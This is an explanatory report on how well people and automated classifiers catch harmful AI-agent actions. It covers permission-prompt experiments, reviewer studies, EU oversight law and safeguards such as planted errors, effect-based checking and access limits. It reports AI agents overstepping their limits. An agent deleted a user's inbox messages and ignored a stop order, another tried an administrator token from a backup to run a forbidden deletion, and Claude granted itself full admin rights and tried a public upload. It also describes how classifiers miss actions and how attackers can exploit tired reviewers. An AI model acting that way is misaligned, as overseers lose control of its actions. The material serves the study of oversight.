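| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both a person and the classifier approved it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so 1,053 human decisions would have added about half a percentage point.

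This is partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their failures had been independent, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Their dependence is about 0.6 on the scale that nuclear engineers use, slightly above "high". With only six cases, the true figure could be much lower or higher.

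But even if the person and the classifier were completely independent, together they would have stopped only 90.5%. The person adds little mainly because they catch so little. Their contribution might be even smaller in practice, since the testers didn't know about the classifier, and people often check less when they know there is another check.

### Was it just the repetition?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. The testers' drop could come from habituation or from a reasonable expectation that the next prompt would be as harmless as the last 50.

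The drop may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more prompts before it appeared. If so, the later group would include a larger share of hasty testers, and some of the difference would have existed from the start.

Repetition can't be the whole problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps most testers approved the prompt without reading it, and the few who read it recognised the danger. Or perhaps everybody read it, but most didn't understand the danger or didn't mind it. The results fit both explanations, but the first is more likely because Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. A better-written prompt would do a lot to help people who misunderstand it, but it wouldn't help people who don't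 read it.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team users, so it had an interest in the result. It hasn't published the list of commands or said how many different ones there were. If the 116 commands the classifier missed were many copies of a few, the overlap between its misses and the testers' would be much less certain than it looks from the table.

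Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The classifier probably wasn't refusing nearly everything, since it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees in an earlier test.

A more serious doubt is whether the testers behaved like people at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that damaging a test environment would do no harm. Someone whose company's customer records are at stake would have more reason to read an action before approving it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

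Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, but real users would have to be nearly four times as good as the testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands. In real use, some dangerous commands also run without any prompt. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and were otherwise just as risky, a 13.6% catch rate in the other sessions would mean that approval stopped only about 10% of dangerous commands overall.

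The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who approve prompts in passing miss most dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about an engineer who sets aside time to review one change to a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves. Careful refusals do happen. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and included some of them because the employee had refused the action.

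Willison accepted the main conclusion, writing that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

### A higher catch rate with plainer prompts

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate under very different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and money. The assistant took 18 actions over an imaginary day. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

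In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were not approving actions automatically.

Several differences from Anthropic's experiment could explain this:

- The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved.
- Unrequested actions made up 39% of the prompts, instead of one prompt in a whole session.
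- The day had only 18 prompts, and people spent about eight seconds on each.

Since the experiments differed in all of these ways at once, we can't tell which difference mattered most. Yan also measured whether people blocked unrequested actions, which were milder than dangerous ones. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't call for but many people might welcome. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

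Yan had another group of 44 people supervise the same assistant with an AI model filtering its actions. The model allowed eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person for approval. These people had fewer prompts to answer, and should have refused most of them, but they blocked only 54% of the unrequested actions. The difference from the 60% blocked without the filter could be chance, but there was no sign that the filter helped people spot overreach.

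Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in situations like these. A third group of 35 people then set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these.

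So people can know in advance that they don't want something and still agree to it when an assistant proposes it. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context. But if people often agree to actions they know they don't want, explaining those actions more clearly won't be enough to stop them.

### Manual and automatic sessions on real projects

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in people's real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, counted as serious harm.

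Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

How strongly this supports auto mode depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to total 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automatic ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions. The two modes would be equally safe, and the whole difference would come from flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were in total, so we can't rule out this explanation.

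Users also chose their own mode. Those who work on live databases may prefer to approve each step because a mistake could do serious damage, and their manual sessions would then have more opportunities for serious harm however well they reviewed. Many users also have rules that let commands run without asking, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may never have appeared in a prompt.

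The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. It is better evidence that serious, unrequested harm can happen under manual approval, because the 6.3% would still support that conclusion even if the flagging were badly skewed.

### Interrupting instead of approving

A user can also let an agent work without asking for approval and stop it if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

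Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users were still supervising, with a better sense of when to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was less generous, saying they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let 91 turns in 100 run without interruption.

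The figures also have explanations that don't involve better supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. An agent working without approval prompts may also do more in each turn, so there is more that a user might want to correct. People who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and some of those corrections may have prevented harm. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude itself classified the interruptions, so these shares are approximate. Nobody counted the dangerous actions that users failed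 to interrupt, so the study doesn't show what share of dangerous actions users stopped.

Interrupting is also weaker than approval in that the user has to notice the problem while the agent is working, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. The agent also has to stop when told. Yan recounts how an AI safety director at Meta told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

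Still, many mistakes can be undone if someone finds them soon enough. When Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions by customers of its programming service, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If one of the other actions was a mistake, a person who didn't approve each step might catch it by examining the finished work.

### Checking the finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an AI agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two more, and had a hidden fault but passed the tests in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

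Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on making the repair, so the difference doesn't show that everyone would find more faults by looking for longer.

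Skill in Python helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixing 17%. But people who said they often used AI agents did no better than those who said they seldom did. This is a reason to doubt that hundreds of sessions with an agent teach people to notice when it has gone wrong, though 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

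Participants fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the session (51%, up from 28%), after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They may have become more careful after learning what they had missed, or the improvement may have come from practice.

Seeing a test fail also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with a failed test, but in 1 of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. With numbers this small, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

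## Does a legal duty of human oversight make the check work?

A law can require an organisation to assign someone to check an AI system's decisions, but that person may still miss mistakes. The European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both rely on such checks, and neither sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or score people for credit, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

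- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A developer can build in a stop button but can't build in resistance to automation bias. The Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of that bias. Such awareness may not help much, since training about automation bias made no difference to professional pilots.

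A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks matters because nurses' double checks were hardly ever independent. But two people who separately compare the same blurred photographs may still make the same mistake. A false match in policing, migration, border control or asylum could lead to someone losing their liberty, yet the two-person rule doesn't apply in those areas if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

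Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a developer starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, private employers could use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

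### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A company can avoid this restriction by having a person make the final decision, so it has a reason to add a human signature even if that person has no real influence on the outcome.

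Data-protection regulators anticipated this problem. Their guidelines say human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and concluded that the review was little more than symbolic. Uber had to show that its employees were really involved, and their approval of the closures was not enough.

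In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction on automated decisions just by having an employee sign off on whatever the score suggests.

These rulings make it harder to pass off a signature as a review, but people who genuinely review a case can still miss most errors, as radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions on mammograms.

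### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies, found two main problems, and argued that oversight rules can do harm.

The policies depend on people judging an algorithm's advice and overriding it when they should, but most of the evidence suggests they can't do this reliably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. Green thought requiring "meaningful" oversight would not solve this, because the usual ways of making it meaningful, such as explaining the algorithm's output, have a poor record too.

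He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can tell critics that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that any mistake is the user's responsibility. This is plausible but harder to test, because we would need to know whether the agency would have rejected the algorithm if nobody had promised to oversee it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident, the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

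One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Elish argued that in both cases public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors and paid too little attention to how the automation had shaped those errors.

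The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Arizona partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the test driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had limited the car's emergency braking.

A legal duty of oversight could make this worse by identifying in advance who can be blamed. The AI Act reduces that danger somewhat because its fines apply to companies and other organisations rather than to the employee who approved the decision, but the employer can still blame that employee.

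### Do overseers correct a biased system?

Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, so overseers should be able to stop an AI system from discriminating. In 2023 researchers at the European Commission tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The professionals saw pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task.

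Some participants chose without help. Others had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and strongly favoured men. People with the second AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without an AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one they favoured men. But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so their choices were probably less skewed towards men than the AI's recommendations, but the bias remained.

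Participants were also biased towards the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, about equally with or without an AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect among 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group. Without an AI, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When the AI recommended only candidates from one group for a high-status job, about 90% of participants' selections favoured that group. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

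Participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between equally good candidates, and real recruiters might take more care. But the experiment also shows why reviewers struggle to catch discrimination. Someone who picks two White candidates and one Black candidate from four equally good ones has done nothing visibly wrong. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, so a person who approves one case at a time never sees it.

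Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal did better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates over 27 months. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone, for jobs where recruiters looked at its list | 0.71 |
| Recruiters, choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
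| Recruiters, choosing from the list and their own searches | 0.85 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |

The recruiters decided when to use the AI, so differences between the jobs may affect the comparison between the last two rows. They also couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or gender, which may have helped. Still, they reduced the AI's bias on the same jobs, and the candidates they found through their own searches after looking at its list were the most balanced, with a ratio of 0.88. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the AI's suggestions can't add candidates it left out.

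### What a catch rate leaves out

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that legal scholars often see oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy. Wilson and colleagues mention other reasons, including accountability and people's ability to challenge the reasoning behind a decision.

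Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan because her income fell last year. An employee can listen when she explains that she was on maternity leave, change the decision, and answer for it if she complains. She might also reasonably feel that a decision this important deserves a person's attention, even if that person would reach the same answer as the system.

An appeal can work even if the reviewer is bad at spotting errors, because the applicant points to the mistake and the reviewer doesn't have to find it among thousands of sound decisions. But appeals help only people who know that something went wrong, and a job applicant whom an AI ranked low because of her gender will probably never find out.

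Measuring a catch rate also requires an agreed correct answer, which may not exist. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased depends on knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. It adds that an overseer who wants to protect applicants' rights has to consider discrimination law, which may not match the developer's statistical definition of fairness.

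These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't excuse a check that fails to catch errors. Under the AI Act, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, so it is fair to ask how many errors get through. A hurried signature doesn't serve the other purposes either, because the applicant gets no real hearing and the employee becomes accountable for a decision they had no time to consider.

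### Requiring a check or requiring proof

If the law only requires a person to check, an organisation can comply by producing the person's name, a training certificate and a log of approvals, none of which shows what the person caught. A law could instead require the organisation to prove that its reviewers catch enough errors, for example by planting errors for them to find. The European rule on aircraft engine covers is a partial example, because it requires a reliable means of verifying that the covers are secure.

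The word "effectively" in Article 14 suggests that a person's presence isn't enough, but the article sets no test or minimum catch rate. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw when overriding an AI's recommendation. Such a record would be much more useful to an investigator than a signature, but it wouldn't show how many wrong recommendations the clinician had accepted.

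For errors with a clear right answer, an organisation can test its reviewers by planting a fairly small number of errors. If reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. If they miss one, the same confidence requires a test with 46 planted errors. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test, and reviewers who suspect a test may try harder than usual.

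A single planted case may not reveal discrimination, so proving it requires a different method. The experts and policymakers Gaudeul and colleagues consulted wanted organisations to assess the outcomes of decisions made with AI, not just compliance with rules. This would mean comparing outcomes for different groups over hundreds or thousands of cases, which no individual reviewer can do while approving cases one at a time.

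Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review both. Without that evidence, an agency could not defend a flawed algorithm by promising that somebody would check its decisions.

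## What would make a human check on AI more reliable?

Some proposals aim to help reviewers catch more errors, for example by asking them fewer questions or testing them with planted mistakes. Others, such as automated review and restricted access, leave less for reviewers to catch. Few researchers have tested these proposals on people who supervise AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, company data and airport security.

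### Asking fewer questions

If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. Let $\ell$ be the number of requests the reviewer has already answered and $C$ their capacity, the number they can answer before they start to tire. Their chance of catching the next dangerous action is

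$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Turan set $s$, the drop in the share of dangerous actions caught for each request beyond capacity, at 0.02 and the minimum share, $r_{\min}$, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests therefore catches all dangerous actions up to that point, half after 50 requests, and a fifth from 65 requests onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day, and ten of them, scattered at random, are dangerous. If this reviewer has to review all 100, they will catch 5.6 of the ten on average. Now suppose a filter sends them only the 30 riskiest-looking actions, including nine of the dangerous ones. They will catch almost all nine, because they hardly tire over 30 reviews.

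But the reviewer can't catch what the filter doesn't send. If it had picked out only five of the dangerous actions, the reviewer would have caught five at most, fewer than with no filter. Write $g$ for the share of dangerous actions that the filter sends on, and $\bar r$ for the reviewer's average catch rate on what they see. Asking less is safer only if

$$g > \frac{\bar r_{\text{all}}}{\bar r_{\text{filtered}}},$$

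which in this example means that the filter has to find at least 57% of the dangerous actions.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and a language model scored the risk of the less obvious ones. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer was asked about every action. Doubling the reviewer's capacity lowered these shares to 22% and 39%.

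An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the system sent only 26%, the attack had no chance of succeeding until there were about 100 routine actions.

None of this involved people. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer who cannot recover by resting. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would have missed most of them even without fatigue.

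Fewer requests might also help because people miss fewer targets when targets are common, and in the example the filter raised the share of dangerous actions from 10% to 30%. But when Yan's filter cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, people were no better at blocking unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire anyone, so the result may not apply to someone who answers hundreds.

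The reliability of a human check also depends on how the system decides when to stop asking for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adapts to its user's past decisions. After a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the agent stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, though it still asked when security-sensitive files were involved. But users who never read the requests also approve nearly all of them, and such a system would then show them even fewer. It would be safer to require approval based on how much harm an action could do.

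### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. People who approved everything out of habit would not reject 39% of plans, so many users must at least be reading them.

But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design or realising that they forgot to mention a requirement. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the agent hasn't started work, whereas refusing a command interrupts a job the user wants finished. If 36 of the 39 rejections per 100 plans were about design, users would reject plans as unsafe no more often than they refuse permissions.

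To find out whether plan review catches more harmful steps than permission prompts do, researchers could plant the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others. Anthropic's figures don't include such a comparison. Plan review would plausibly do better, because a plan is usually in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. A plan can also show how several harmless-looking steps add up to something harmful.

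A plan can't show everything the agent will do, though. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions, but agents improvise when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Even a user who read the original plan carefully might not have foreseen this. The automated reviewer blocked the upload, so plan approval probably works best when something else checks the individual actions.

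Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if companies train agents on users' approvals, agents could learn to write plans that are easy to skim and approve. They suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work and show all the changes together, instead of asking for approval at each step. This would reduce interruptions, but people are not very good at checking finished work either. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 39% of hidden faults in an agent's code.

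### Planting known errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work by adding pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. They get one message if they don't respond to an added picture within a set time, and another if they correctly detect it. If they report a threat when the machine has not added one, they are told that too, so they know that whatever they saw is really in the bag.

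Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use this technique, called threat image projection, to measure how well screeners detect threats. Airports could hardly measure this with real bombs, because most screeners never see one. The measurements can also show when detection gets worse. A study of projection data, cited in the Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA's newsletter *Science Security* (2018), found that screeners' performance fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high.

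The technique is also meant to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare and giving quick feedback. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites earlier studies as evidence that the technique improves attention and detection. In laboratory searches, planted targets helped people most in finding other targets of the same kind, so a screener who sees many false guns may not get much better at finding bombs. Screeners could also learn to recognise individual images, which is one reason to replace at least 100 images every year. Some false images look unrealistic, and spotting those doesn't prove that a screener would spot a real weapon.

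An AI agent's software could do something similar with permission prompts. It would occasionally show a dangerous command that the agent had not proposed, and tell the user straight away whether they had caught it. The software would have to ensure that the command never ran, as Anthropic's experiment did. If one real command in 10,000 were dangerous, planting a fake one in every 100 prompts would make dangerous commands look about 100 times as common.

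Tests with planted commands would measure a whole team's catch rate more precisely than one person's. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted commands in a month, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 50 reviewers and 1,000 planted commands, the uncertainty in the team's average catch rate shrinks to about three percentage points either way.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, their employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. They caution that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to judge employees. A reviewer who fears a bad score might also start refusing anything unfamiliar, so the employer would have to count false alarms as well as misses.

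It isn't clear how much of the airport experience would carry over, because examining bags is a screener's job, while a programmer answering a prompt is usually trying to do something else. The choice of planted errors matters too. A reviewer would easily recognise a command to erase the whole disk, but catching it would show little about whether they could spot an agent deleting the wrong branch.

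### Letting software check first

Automated review saves time and doesn't depend on the person's attention. In Anthropic's own experiment, it caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. The user takes over again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, although those who chose it may already have been more productive.

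An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), found that auto mode failed to block most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In the tasks tested, the user's aim was clear but the limits of what they had authorised were not. The 128 scenarios covered four routine jobs, including deleting old branches and restarting services (Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*).

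Many of these actions never reached the classifier because Anthropic had allowed the agent to edit files inside a project without review. When the usual tool was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed most of the unauthorised actions it did review. It was better at stopping sweeping changes than precise actions on the wrong target, and it mistakenly blocked more legitimate actions when a task involved a high-risk system.

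Anthropic had reported a much lower miss rate of 17%, on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what it was authorised to do. The two results don't contradict each other, because Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their result shows how auto mode handles difficult requests, but is weak evidence of how often it fails in everyday use. A Claude model decided which actions in the test were unauthorised, and although people checked its decisions, reasonable users might disagree about some of them.

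Anthropic has since worked with the safety company Apollo Research to strengthen auto mode, reducing the share of artificial attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. But these were deliberate attacks, so the improvement doesn't show that auto mode now handles vague requests better.

Another test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The models already resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, so it had little room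 to improve the result.

Most automated reviewers judge a command by its text, so they have the same difficulty as a person when a harmless-looking command runs harmful code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tried judging commands by their effects instead. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there without showing the agent the output.
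3. It summarises what happened, including changes to files, attempts to connect to the internet and any reading of passwords.
4. A language model compares this summary with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If it doesn't, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

For example, the same standard command for clearing temporary files might delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another. The summary would show this difference, which the operator couldn't see from the command's text alone.

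Caper let harm through in 7.8% of tasks whose danger was hidden inside a tool, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems that Wu and colleagues tested. It blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues designed those tasks themselves, and Caper's lead was smaller on tasks designed by another group, where it let harm through in 6.7% of tasks compared with at least 14.8%.

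A summary of the code's effects might help human reviewers too. A person can see that "this will delete your source files" is a problem without understanding the code. Wu and colleagues tested only automated approval, so we don't know how much a summary would help human reviewers, who would still have to read it.

### Limits that need no judgement

An agent that has no access to a company's live database can't delete it, even if someone carelessly approves its commands. Access limits are the closest equivalent to the interlocks that worked in aviation and medicine, because they work even when nobody is paying attention.

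*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a gate that refused forbidden requests. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. None crossed one with the gate in place, which refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one task, the gate refused seven attempts by an agent to use a forbidden deletion function. The agent had tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's access token from a backup file. The test was small and the analysis fixed in advance was inconclusive, so it can't show how much a gate reduces the risk, but it does show why a written rule protects less than a gate if the agent can get an administrator's token.

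Some limits that look like interlocks still depend on judgement. Anthropic has designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. The user can't override this without leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. But the block works only if the classifier detects that the command would send secrets out. An agent with no connection to outside sites can't send secrets to them, even if the classifier misses the command.

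Another of Anthropic's incidents shows the same difference. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected this, but detection wouldn't have mattered if the account Claude was using had lacked the power to grant administrative roles.

Organisations can also limit the damage by making actions reversible or delaying their effects. Each limit still leaves people something to do:

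| Limit | What it prevents | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No access to live systems or their passwords | Direct damage to those systems | Set the permissions, and resist widening them for convenience |
| Connections only to approved sites | Leaks to any other site | Choose the sites carefully, since an approved one can still receive secrets |
| Backups that the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Notice the loss before the backup expires |
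| A delay before deletions or payments become final | Immediate, irreversible harm | Look for mistakes during the delay |

Delays work best when people will notice the mistake without looking for it. Suppose a company's software hides deleted records at once but erases them a week later. Staff who need the records will soon find them missing and ask for them back. Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, they don't have to predict what a command will do.

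Reversing an action also has limits. Backups are a good defence against deletion but almost useless against leaks, because restoring a folder doesn't retrieve an email or make a leaked password secret again. Caper can undo only changes inside the isolated workspace, which is why Wu and colleagues cut off its access to the internet.

People can also remove the limits, as many Claude Code users have done by letting some commands run without approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or switch off permission checks, so users don't accidentally loosen these controls by downloading someone else's project. They can still make either change themselves.

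Restricting access also makes an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't change a live database can't repair it in an emergency. When work requires such access, somebody still has to decide what the agent may do.

### Choosing and supporting the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways for employers to help reviewers. Reviewers would take compulsory breaks, share long or high-stakes jobs in shifts, and rotate between tasks. They would regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. Employers would also separate reviewers from anyone who gains when an action goes ahead, and stop rewarding them for how much work they approve.

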